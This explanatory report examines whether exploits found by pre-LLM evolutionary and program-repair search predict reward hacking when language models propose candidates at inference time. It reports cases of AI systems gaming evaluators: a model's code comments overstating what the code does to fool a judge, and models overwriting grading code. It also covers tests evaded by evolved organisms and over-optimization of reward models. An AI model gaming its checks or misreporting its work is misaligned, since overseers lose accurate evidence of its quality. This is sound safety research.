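# How far search exploits from before language models predict language-model search at inference time

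## Search, evaluators and the question of transfer

In computing, *search* solves a problem by generating many candidate solutions, scoring them, and keeping or building on the best. Researchers have used it to repair faulty programs, design lenses and work out gaits for simulated robots. More recently, they have applied it to the outputs of language models, programs that learn from a large body of human writing to predict how a text continues. *Inference-time search* is search that runs while the model is in use and leaves its weights (the numbers learned in training) unchanged.

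Older search programs often scored well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without solving the intended problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of this from people who work with evolutionary algorithms, which are search methods modeled on biological evolution. Language models are now used inside similar search procedures, and people disagree about whether the older cases predict how these newer searches will behave.

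### The four parts of a search

Every search has a proposer, which produces candidates, and an evaluator, which scores them. It also has a selection rule, which settles which candidates survive, and a budget, which caps how many candidates the search may generate and score. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, describe inference-time search in similar terms, as a proposal distribution plus a "verifier", their word for the evaluator. A survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, puts the whole procedure in one line:

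p* = argmax V(p), over all p in A(π, Q, C)

Here Q is the problem, π the language model, C the limit on computation, and A the set of candidates that the search reaches under those conditions. V is the evaluator's score, and p* is the candidate that the search returns. The formula does not include true quality. A flaw in V matters only if A contains a candidate that benefits from it, and the proposer strongly influences what A contains.

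An evolutionary algorithm proposes new candidates by copying an existing one and changing the copy at random. It scores the result with a *fitness function*, the evolutionary name for an evaluator. Genetic programming applies this to computer code. Its operators mutate a program or recombine it with another "without knowledge of what it computes" (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026, *AgenticEvolve*). Most of these changes break the program, and selection discards the broken versions.

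A language model can take the place of the random operator. It gives every possible output some probability, and the *prior* is that set of probabilities before any selection. An output is *on-prior* if it is likely enough to turn up in practical sampling and *off-prior* if it is far too unlikely. *GAE* (2026), a paper on program search for scientific discovery, says that with a fixed model, the edits available to the search stay within a "static and pre-trained distribution". The paper treats this limit as a bottleneck and removes it by training the model further during the search. The same limit is the main reason for hope in the debate about safety.

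### Search methods that use a language model

*Best-of-n* is the simplest search method. It draws n outputs from the model, scores each, and returns the highest-scoring one. Because the draws are independent, every candidate is something the model could also write without search.

*Tree search* scores unfinished outputs and extends the promising ones. Snell and colleagues used a version called beam search on competition mathematics problems. It samples N first steps of a solution, scores them, keeps the best N/M, samples M continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed. Monte Carlo tree search allocates effort more flexibly. It extends the branch with the highest sum of its average score so far and a bonus that shrinks each time the search returns to it, so the search eventually revisits neglected branches.

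*Evolutionary program search* uses the loop of genetic programming, with a language model producing the mutations. The search keeps a population of programs, shows the model one or more of them with their scores, asks for a better one, and evaluates the reply. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the best-known systems of this kind, found new mathematical constructions and faster algorithms. In one *AgenticEvolve* task, items arrive one at a time, and a program must choose a bin for each. The evaluator runs the program on 100 hidden sequences of 120 items and computes e, the fraction by which the number of bins used exceeds a theoretical minimum. The program's fitness is 1/(1 + e). An archive groups programs by features such as complexity and keeps the fittest in each group, so that one early success does not displace all the others.

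Unlike best-of-n, evolutionary program search puts each winning program back into the prompt, which changes what the model is likely to write next. This matters for safety because a program that is unlikely given the original request may become quite likely once the prompt contains an intermediate version of it.

Most search budgets are modest. Snell and colleagues used up to 256 samples per problem. A later survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives typical Monte Carlo tree search budgets of 16 to 128 complete attempts in mathematics and 16 to 64 in coding. Peng and colleagues evaluated 90 programs per run, and up to 180 with the older system they compared against. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a much larger budget, running best-of-n with n as high as 60,000 to check a prediction made from smaller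 runs.

### Unit tests, process reward models and judges

A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. A set of unit tests can serve as an evaluator that scores code by the number of tests it passes. Unit tests take little compute and give the same result every time if the code is deterministic, but they cover only what their author thought to check. They also exist only for some tasks. Where there is no test suite or proof checker, searchers rely instead on majority voting among the answers or on learned models, as *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes.

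A *process reward model* is a learned model that scores each step of a piece of reasoning, which suits it to tree search. Snell and colleagues trained theirs without human labels. They had the language model complete a sample solution several times from each step, and trained the reward model to predict how often those completions reached the right answer. They had first tried a public set of human step labels, but even best-of-n easily exploited the reward model trained on it. They guessed that this was because GPT-4 had written the solutions in the public set, while their search ran over outputs from PaLM 2.

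A *language-model judge* is a language model prompted to grade outputs. It needs no extra training and can grade nearly anything people can put into words. In some systems the judge and the proposer are the same model, so they share any blind spots.

### Scoring error, exploits and over-optimization

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used GenProg, a genetic-programming system that repairs software, to try to fix a buggy sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. This program passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In this report, an *intended solution* is a candidate that does what the evaluator's writers wanted, such as a correct sorting program. The empty-list program is an *exploit*, a candidate that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator and is not an intended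 solution.

Now suppose that the tests are sound but use only ten random lists, and that many candidates sort nine lists out of ten correctly. Each of them has about a 35 percent chance of passing all ten tests by luck. A search over many such programs will return a lucky one, and its perfect score will overstate its quality. This is *scoring error picked up by selection*, which Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Testing on new lists distinguishes the two cases, because the lucky program's score drops on average while the empty-list program passes every time.

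Scoring error is also the milder problem. Gao and colleagues use a simple model in which the score equals true quality plus independent random noise. If quality and noise both follow a bell curve and vary equally, a candidate that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better. Half the apparent gain is noise, but choosing a higher score still gives a better candidate on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The players will be less exceptional in ability than in height, but choosing taller players still helps.

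A search shows *over-optimization* when increasing its budget raises the evaluator's score but lowers true quality. Khalaf and colleagues define it by a threshold in search strength, beyond which the score keeps rising but expected true quality is lower than it was at the threshold. (They call this "reward hacking", a phrase that other writers use for single exploits.) They prove that, for methods including best-of-n, true quality changes direction at most once as search strength increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Any flawed evaluator could therefore lead to over-optimization, but no one can be certain that it will without knowing how its score relates to true quality.

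Simple noise cannot make true quality fall, so an observed fall needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues observed such a fall when they used a large reward model in place of true human preference and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They attribute the fall to selection pushing outputs beyond the range in which the small models had learned to judge. For example, a grader trained only on cases where longer answers were better will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They leave open the possibility that a less simple kind of noise also contributed.

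A search can find an exploit without over-optimizing. For example, a search that occasionally returns an empty list may still return better programs on average as its budget grows. Both problems seem to have occurred in Snell and colleagues' mathematics experiments. On the easier problems, beam search lost accuracy as the budget rose from 4 to 256 samples, which is over-optimization. They also found solutions padded with repetitive, empty steps and others only one or two steps long, which look like exploits of the process reward model. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a milder result that is easy to mistake for over-optimization. Guided search started ahead of plain repeated sampling and then fell behind because it improved more slowly, which does not by itself mean that it got worse.

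### Does the old record carry over?

The sorting case shows why it is not obvious whether exploits transfer. Under the order-only test, a correct program and one that returns an empty list tie for first place, so which one the search returns depends mostly on which the proposer reaches more often. Random mutation reaches the empty list more easily, because far more small edits make a program return nothing than repair it. A language model with the same buggy program in its prompt was trained on many correct sorting functions, so nearly everything it writes will be an attempt to sort.

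This changes if the evaluator also rewards speed, because the empty-list program then beats every correct program and wins if it is sampled even once. Suppose the model writes such a program once in ten thousand attempts. Best-of-16 would then find it in about one run in 600, best-of-256 in about one in 40, and best-of-60,000 almost always. With the same model and the same flaw in the evaluator, the prior gives good protection at 16 samples and practically none at 60,000.

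The question is what to expect from search when a model of human text makes the proposals, given what search did with blind ones. This matters in practice because search can give a weak model some of the abilities of a strong one. Snell and colleagues compared a small model given extra computation at inference with a model about 14 times larger, at equal total computation. The small model could come out ahead on problems it could already sometimes solve, but extra search helped very little on the hardest ones. So a developer who has examined a model one output at a time, and found it limited and harmless, has not yet examined the model together with the loop around it. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a text predictor with no goals, no memory and no long plans answers a request for paperclips with a short script that queries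 the model repeatedly and runs whatever comes back. Any optimization that follows happens in the loop, "evolving around the model", and the model itself is no smarter than before. The story isn't evidence that such a loop would work as well as described, but it does show that the strong optimization would be in the loop and would last only while the search runs.

Some argue that the older failures came from combining a flawed evaluator with hard selection, so changing the proposer will not prevent them. Others argue that a model trained on human text proposes natural, intended solutions, and that strange exploits are so unlikely under its prior that no realistic search budget will reach them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that the prior protects only as long as the search adds little, because search becomes more dangerous to the same degree that it becomes more powerful than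 the model alone. Another objection is that the protective prior belongs to models fresh from pretraining, and that developers now also train models by reinforcement learning against tests and graders, which may already have made exploits likely before any search begins.

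## What search exploited before language models

Most of the older cases were published as anecdotes from the people whose experiments went wrong. Lehman and colleagues published 32 such anecdotes from evolutionary computing. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, added 26 from machine learning more broadly, a few recent enough to involve language models. Not every anecdote is an exploit, because both collections also include searches that surprised people by succeeding.

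The exploits fall into five kinds, according to what someone would have to repair.

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | What a repair changes |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Rounding, overflow or coarse time steps give some candidates a wrong score | The arithmetic |
| Simulated physics | The simulator's rules allow something that the real system forbids | The rules |
| Scoring pipeline | The code that runs candidates and records results misreads an outcome, or lets a candidate alter it | The code around the measurement |
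| Gap in the wording of the goal | The evaluator accurately measures something other than what people wanted | The measure itself |
| Error in a learned model | A model trained on data gives wrong answers about candidates unlike that data | The training data, or how the search uses the model |

### Numerical precision and simulated physics

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The plane's hook catches a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A simulator scored each candidate, giving high scores for low stress on the plane, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected to need many generations, but candidates with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so violently that the force became too large for the simulator to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, which counted as low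 stress. Lehman and colleagues don't mention a fix. The episode led to work on using evolution deliberately to find software bugs.

Karl Sims's virtual creatures, from 1994, had bodies made of jointed blocks, with small networks that drove the joints. Mutation and recombination altered both. A physics simulator ran each creature for about ten simulated seconds and scored it on a skill such as swimming or jumping. A typical run kept a population of 300 for 50 to 100 generations and replaced four-fifths of it each generation, for a total of between 12,000 and 24,000 creatures. At first the simulator used the Euler method, which treats velocity as constant within each short time step. That works for slow movements, but the errors grow with fast ones. Some swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that the accumulated errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Sims's finished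 system used a method that estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary.

Nick Cheney's soft robots exploited a similar shortcut in their simulator. To save computation, it used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells. During one long step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the force that corrected the error pushed them up again, so the robots vibrated across the floor. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact, set a minimum body size and changed how the simulator determined its time step.

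Other flaws were in the simulated physics. Sims's jumping creatures threw themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested energy model as the evaluator. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next search's result violated a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

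A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a neural network's weights and favors those that raise the score, to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The search found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the second. The platforms blinked and points kept accumulating, raising the best score on record from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers did not know about the bug, but they had worked on a different version.

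Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behavior by trial and error, has also found such flaws. In a hide-and-seek experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, hiders learned to push ramps through the walls of the play area so that seekers could not climb the ramps. Seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, because the simulator let them move themselves even when they were off the ground.

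### The scoring pipeline

GenProg, the program-repair system behind the empty-list example, cost $8 per repaired bug, according to *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues). It also produced many more failures like that example. Weimer, one of its developers, described some of them in a 2013 talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. In one experiment, the tests compared a program's output with a file of trusted output. One candidate deleted the file and printed nothing, which the tests counted as a match. The whole population shared that file, so every other candidate then scored perfectly too.

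When GenProg worked on the PHP language, its test wrapper and PHP's interpreted exit codes differently, so a version of PHP that always crashed counted as passing. A limit on processor time, meant to catch infinite loops, led to programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time. The developers fixed such flaws one at a time, by correcting the tests or forbidding the behavior. Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. Similar test code now also scores programs that language models write.

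The pipeline that search exploits can include other programs. At the University of Texas in 1997, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, could choose squares extremely far away. When it did, opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs, or digital organisms, from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system moved the mutant to a separate test environment, measured its copying rate and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Rates held steady for a while and then rose, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever they received the inputs that the test environment always supplied. Ofria randomized the inputs, which helped only partly. Some organisms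 now performed the tasks that speed up copying only some of the time, at random, so they had a fair chance of looking slow during the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each family line and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. Selection had kept whatever variants the test failed to catch, so the organisms' behavior looked like deception even though they had no notion of an examiner.

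### Gaps in the wording of the goal

Sometimes the evaluator works as its writer intended and still rewards the wrong thing. Sims scored land creatures on their average speed over the ground, hoping for legs or snake-like motion. Tall, rigid creatures won by falling over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse and settle before scoring began.

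Peter Krcah ran into the same problem with a similar system, and changing the measure did not fix it. Krcah first scored jumping by the greatest height a creature's center of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into towers that never moved. Krcah then measured how high the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Creatures evolved with a heavy head on a long pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole upward as they toppled, scoring nearly ten times better than before.

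The best-documented case comes from Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. They wanted a circuit that oscillates at 25,000 cycles per second without capacitors, the components that normally set the timing. A genetic algorithm chose the connections among ten transistors on a real circuit board. Setting up a circuit took less than a millisecond, letting it settle took five and sampling its output took two, so the board could score a candidate in about eight milliseconds. The fitness function was:

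fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz, and fitness = a otherwise

Here a is the average strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples, and k a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards closeness to the target. The flaw is the separate term a, which rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell included it because transistor networks almost never oscillate by chance, and earlier experiments that rewarded only oscillation had given the search no partial successes to improve.

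Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored well by acting as radio receivers. They used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals stayed steady enough over two milliseconds to look like oscillation. Bird and Layzell describe no fix, because they were more interested in how evolution had built a new kind of sensor. Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and a few stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The circuits ran on physical hardware, so a perfect simulator would not have prevented the radio exploit.

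GenProg also exploited gaps in its tests. A small web server called nullhttpd had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which send data to a server. GenProg closed the hole by removing POST, and the patched server passed all five tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found that this was typical. Of the 110 GenProg patches they examined that gave the right output on every test, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality.

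### Errors in a learned model

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) replaced a simulator with a neural network that had learned to imitate one. The task, from the video game Doom, was to dodge fireballs for as long as possible. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained networks to compress each frame and to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. They then searched for a controller entirely inside this learned game, using CMA-ES, which samples sets of controller weights from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution toward the sets that score best. Each generation had 64 controllers that played 16 games each, for a total of 1,024 games. A companion search on a car-racing game used the same method and ran for 1,800 generations, or about 1.8 million attempts.

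In early experiments, a controller trained inside a learned model of a game found ways to move that kept the simulated monsters from firing and made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The model was reliable only for play similar to the random play in its training data, and the search moved away from such play. The controller also had access to the model's internal state, which made the model's errors easier to find.

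To fix this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the learned game more random by raising a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.10, controllers survived an average of 2,086 steps in the learned game, close to the maximum of 2,100, but only 193 in the real one, compared with 210 for random play. At 1.15 they survived 918 steps in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one, and at 1.30 both figures fell to around 750. The low-temperature result is weaker evidence about search than it looks, because the monsters in the learned game did not fire at that setting, whatever the controller did. Almost any controller would have scored well, so search wasn't needed to expose the error. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of an exploit, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't say how often the fireballs vanished.

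Process reward models and language-model judges are learned evaluators too, so this is the older case most like them.

### Which shared features matter

In most of these searches, random changes produced the candidates and a program scored them using little compute. The searches could often evaluate many candidates, and many exploits developed through a series of small improvements. Exceptions help show which of these conditions an exploit needs and which only tended to accompany it.

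Small improvements clearly mattered for the radio, since Layzell's search made no progress until noise earned some reward. GenProg hardly used them, because most of its faulty programs failed only one test, as Qi and colleagues point out, so there were no intermediate scores to guide the search toward a repair. RSRepair, a similar system that searches at random, reportedly found patches faster. A search needs small rewarded steps when the exploit is many changes away, but not when it takes a single change, such as deleting a line of code.

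Search did not always need many candidates to find an exploit. Sims's runs tried roughly 50 to 90 times as many candidates as the 256 samples in Snell and colleagues' largest language-model searches, but the overflow exploit in Feldt's search appeared almost immediately.

Fast, inexpensive scoring matters mainly because it lets a search evaluate many candidates. In one experiment in Dharna and colleagues' collection, people compared pairs of video clips and chose the one in which a robot claw came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers added visual cues to help people judge depth. Human judgment is slow and expensive, but the robot trained on a reward function inferred from people's choices.

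Search can also find exploits when the score guides its proposals. CycleGAN, an image-translation system, learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, and its score depended on recovering the original photograph. It was trained by gradient descent, which calculates which changes would improve the score before each update. The system hid details of the photograph in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see, and used the pattern to rebuild the photograph.

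Like the evolutionary searches, CycleGAN was not steered toward solutions that a person would recognize. Such searches tend to return whatever scores well and is easiest to reach. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici saw this in a case that involved no exploit. They evolved simple two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light, expecting a well-known design that steers with small turns. Many of the robots instead reached the light by spinning, which worked well and arose from a far larger share of the possible settings than the textbook design did. Deletions are similarly easy to reach in program repair. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can do little except remove functionality, and it found test-passing patches for 27 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg.

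Every case required an exploit that scored at least as well as any intended solution within reach, selection that relied on the score, and a proposer that could find the exploit within the budget. It is much harder to tell whether the proposer also needed to have no leaning toward human solutions, because hardly any of the older searches had such a leaning. Prophet, another repair system, comes closest. It learned what successful patches look like from a large history of human code changes and tried the most promising candidates first. On GenProg's benchmark, it correctly repaired 14 bugs, compared with GenProg's 2. This gives some support to the idea that a human-like prior protects against exploits, but Prophet also searched a different set of candidates, so the prior may not explain the whole difference.

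### The missing denominator

Lehman and colleagues asked digital-evolution mailing lists for anecdotes and selected from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the searches that found no exploit, so the collection cannot show how often searches find one. Dharna and colleagues also selected their 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented, and conclude that unexpected behavior is "commonplace in modern AI". That may be true, but selected cases cannot establish how common the behavior is.

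Some exploits also go unreported, because researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix the evaluator, run the search again and publish only the final result. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims put some of the cheating in a reel of outtakes. A collection of anecdotes can't establish whether the true rate of such surprises is higher or lower than it seems. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners about how often they happen.

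Half of Bird and Layzell's 20 runs produced real oscillators, so at most half produced a radio. They do not report the exact number.

The 2012 GenProg study of automatic program repair reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. Qi and colleagues rechecked them and found that for 37 of the 55, none of the patches gave the right output even on the original tests. Some of the test scripts had checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error. Patches for the other 18 bugs did pass, but only 2 of those bugs had a correct patch, so 53 of the 55 reported repairs were wrong. Two related systems did little better, with correct patches for 2 of 24 bugs and 3 of 105.

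Those figures come from one benchmark, and 36 of its 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program did. GenProg's developers also judge it more favorably. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues value GenProg mainly as proof that a program can generate useful patches for real bugs, and a very low success rate would not contradict that. Weimer reports that a sixth test was enough to get a high-quality repair for nullhttpd.

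Better tests did not have that effect on the larger benchmark. When Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and reran those searches, GenProg found no patches, probably partly because it could rarely reach a correct repair. A later system could reach correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have generated only 3 of those patches. When a proposer cannot produce the intended solution, almost anything that passes a weak test will be an exploit. GenProg's failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of the failure rate for a proposer that often writes correct code.

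## The view that the same failures should be expected

Even if GenProg's failure rate is a poor guide to language models, two arguments suggest that search over their outputs will still go wrong. The argument from selection is that a search keeps whatever its evaluator overrates, regardless of what proposed it. The argument from knowledge is that a language model proposes different candidates than random mutation does, so search will find different flaws, sometimes sooner.

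### The argument from selection

The argument has four premises:

1. A search returns the candidate with the highest score.
2. The evaluator overrates some candidates.
3. The proposer can produce at least one of these within the budget.
4. That candidate scores higher than every intended solution the search produces.

The search therefore returns an overrated candidate. Selection does not depend on where a candidate came from or what it was meant to do. The proposer matters only because it determines which candidates the search can reach.

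Dharna and colleagues describe optimization as "agnostic to human intent" and expect search with language models to exploit a flawed score as older search did. They point out that different methods keep arriving at similar exploits. Sims's evolved creatures fell over instead of walking, and reinforcement learning later found similar tricks with body shape in a two-dimensional simulator. An evolutionary method produced a six-legged robot that moved upside down without using its feet, and reinforcement learning produced a humanoid that moved on its hips. These exploits do not depend on one search algorithm, but none of the methods began with a bias toward human solutions, so the pattern is weaker evidence about language models.

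Economists know a version of the argument as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". IBM, for example, once paid programmers by the line of code, which made line counts an even worse guide to productivity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combined the law with the optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis. The Arbital essay *Goodhart's Curse* claims that optimizing a proxy tends to find the places where the proxy exceeds the true value, and that the problem gets worse as the space of options grows. The essay is about a powerful AI choosing among vastly many options, so it does not establish how much goes wrong with 16 or 256 samples.

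### The optimizer's curse in numbers

Suppose ten programs all deserve a score of 70, and the evaluator adds independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning program will therefore score about 77.7 on average, nearly 8 points more than it deserves. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Its example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse*, has three equally good options and an overstatement of 0.85 standard deviations.

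The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, N. It is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations, a bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-n. The actual values are about 1.8 for 16 candidates, 2.8 for 256 and 4.3 for 60,000.

In the extreme case where all candidates are equally good, choosing among them gains nothing. When their true quality also varies, as in Gao and colleagues' simple model, the search still helps, but the score exaggerates the gain.

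Selection does real harm when the evaluator judges some candidates much less accurately than others. In an example from Arbital, five options are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth minus $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad options receives the highest estimate about nine times in ten, so choosing the highest estimate loses about $17 on average, compared with $5 for choosing at random. An exploit is like one of the bad options, whose value the evaluator measures poorly.

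Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result. They treat the score as true quality V plus an independent error X, and select only candidates that score above a threshold t. If very large errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution), raising t makes expected true quality grow without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. If large errors are common enough compared with equally large differences in quality (a heavy-tailed distribution), then:

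E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t grows

In that case, candidates with extreme scores are on average no better than unselected ones, because an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error.

Kwa and colleagues also had a chat model, Llama 7B-chat, write 16,000 short texts and scored them with a real reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed error and is mildly reassuring about best-of-n at ordinary budgets. However, 16,000 samples would probably miss an exploit that turns up once in a million. The reassuring half of the theorem also assumes that error is independent of quality, which they say seems untrue in practice.

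An evaluator can also overrate candidates without any random error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model predicts outcomes accurately on past data. The model recommends the most extreme treatment, where data are sparse and the true benefit is zero. Checking the choice against a separate portion of the past data does not reveal the mistake, because data on that treatment are sparse there too.

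The optimizer's curse also appears when a language model proposes the candidates. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small test set. When the loop reused a set of 16 test questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

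After the first round, at most 39 percent of the rewrites in any setting were real improvements, which makes a rule of keeping whatever scores better misleading. If a change that lowers true accuracy by one standard deviation of the scoring error is accepted, its measured effect is on average 1.5 standard deviations too favorable, so the loop records a gain even though true accuracy fell. Even so, true accuracy did not decline in Hu and Tang's preregistered runs, although it had in earlier exploratory ones. An instruction that scores well by chance is also not an exploit. These results confirm that selection inflates scores whatever the proposer, but not that it will find an exploit such as the empty-list program.

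Evolutionary program search applies selection repeatedly, which gives a single exploit more influence. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. It proposes having a separate agent read each program that passes evaluation and exclude suspected exploits from the parent pool.

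### Compression and amplification

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer an explanation of why evaluators overrate anything. What people want from an output depends on many features, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. If z stands for those features, x for the request and y for the output, then true quality is f(z; x, y). The evaluator reports only

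e(x, y) = C(z; x, y)

where C is a *compression operator* that reduces the features to a simple score. Very different outputs can receive the same score. GenProg's order-only sorting test, for instance, gave a correct program and the empty-list program identical marks. Wang and colleagues call this *objective compression*. *Optimization amplification* is their term for what strong search then does, which is to push toward the evaluator's blind spots because high scores take less computation to reach there.

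They add a third force, in which a model and its evaluator adapt to each other over repeated training. This force doesn't apply to a single inference-time search, where the model's weights, and usually the evaluator, stay fixed.

Wang and colleagues go too far in calling reward hacking the "inevitable consequence" of optimizing under such compression. Reducing quality to a single number does no harm if the number keeps outputs in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that an evaluator that ranks all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-n, whatever model supplies the samples. Wang and colleagues also cite Khalaf and colleagues as showing that true quality inevitably rises and then declines under many inference-time methods. As described earlier, that theorem also allows true quality to keep rising.

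The account is more useful for locating the disagreement. Compression explains why an exploit can match an intended solution, but which one a search reaches first depends on the proposer, as the sorting example showed.

### The argument from knowledge

Human writing contains many accounts of how to beat evaluators. Programmers discuss how to skip a failing test, players publish glitches in games, and manuals teach persuasion. A model that has learned from such text may readily write some exploits. Dharna and colleagues conclude that language models give an optimizer a "semantically rich toolkit", and that exploits will rely less on low-level quirks of a simulator and more on meaning and social convention. In one of their cases, a model wrote comments that exaggerated what its code did, and a language-model judge accepted them as accurate.

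Developers of these searches have drawn similar conclusions from experience. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that having a language model write code and then running the code to judge it seems particularly prone to reward hacking, because code can interfere with whatever runs it in so many ways. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study that followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments, calls the system's exploits "particularly ingenious" and attributes this to the language model that rewrites the code. One program, for example, defined its own kind of list and changed what the list's length meant.

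Some direct evidence suggests that text about cheating makes cheating more likely. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of documents, one describing Claude, Anthropic's language model, as prone to reward hacking and the other describing it as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. They continued training several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited exploits. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent with the first set and fell from 4.7 to 3.5 percent with the second.

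A more blatant exploit was much rarer. In a Python task, the models saw grading code that their own code could overwrite, and comments pointing out this weakness. After light further training that rewarded only the format of answers, a smaller model tried to overwrite the test in 0.02 percent of cases. When its training also included the documents about reward hacking, it tried in 0.09 percent of cases and succeeded in 0.03 percent. Such rates matter more in a search, which makes many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.03 percent chance of success, 256 samples would include a successful overwrite about 7 percent of the time.

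That calculation applies to a model trained on about 150 million tokens (pieces of words) of documents about its own supposed cheating, far more concentrated than anything in ordinary training data. When Hu and colleagues then gave the model realistic training as an assistant, overwriting fell to zero or to a rate indistinguishable from zero. The experiment shows that descriptions alone can shift the prior, but it doesn't measure how far natural text has shifted it.

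Knowledge of code also affects how much a single edit can fix. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested this with a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor) and asked whether one mutation could repair them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 trials. A language model with 300 million parameters, small even then, could fix all five in one edit. It had been trained on programmers' changes to real code, so it could make several related changes together.

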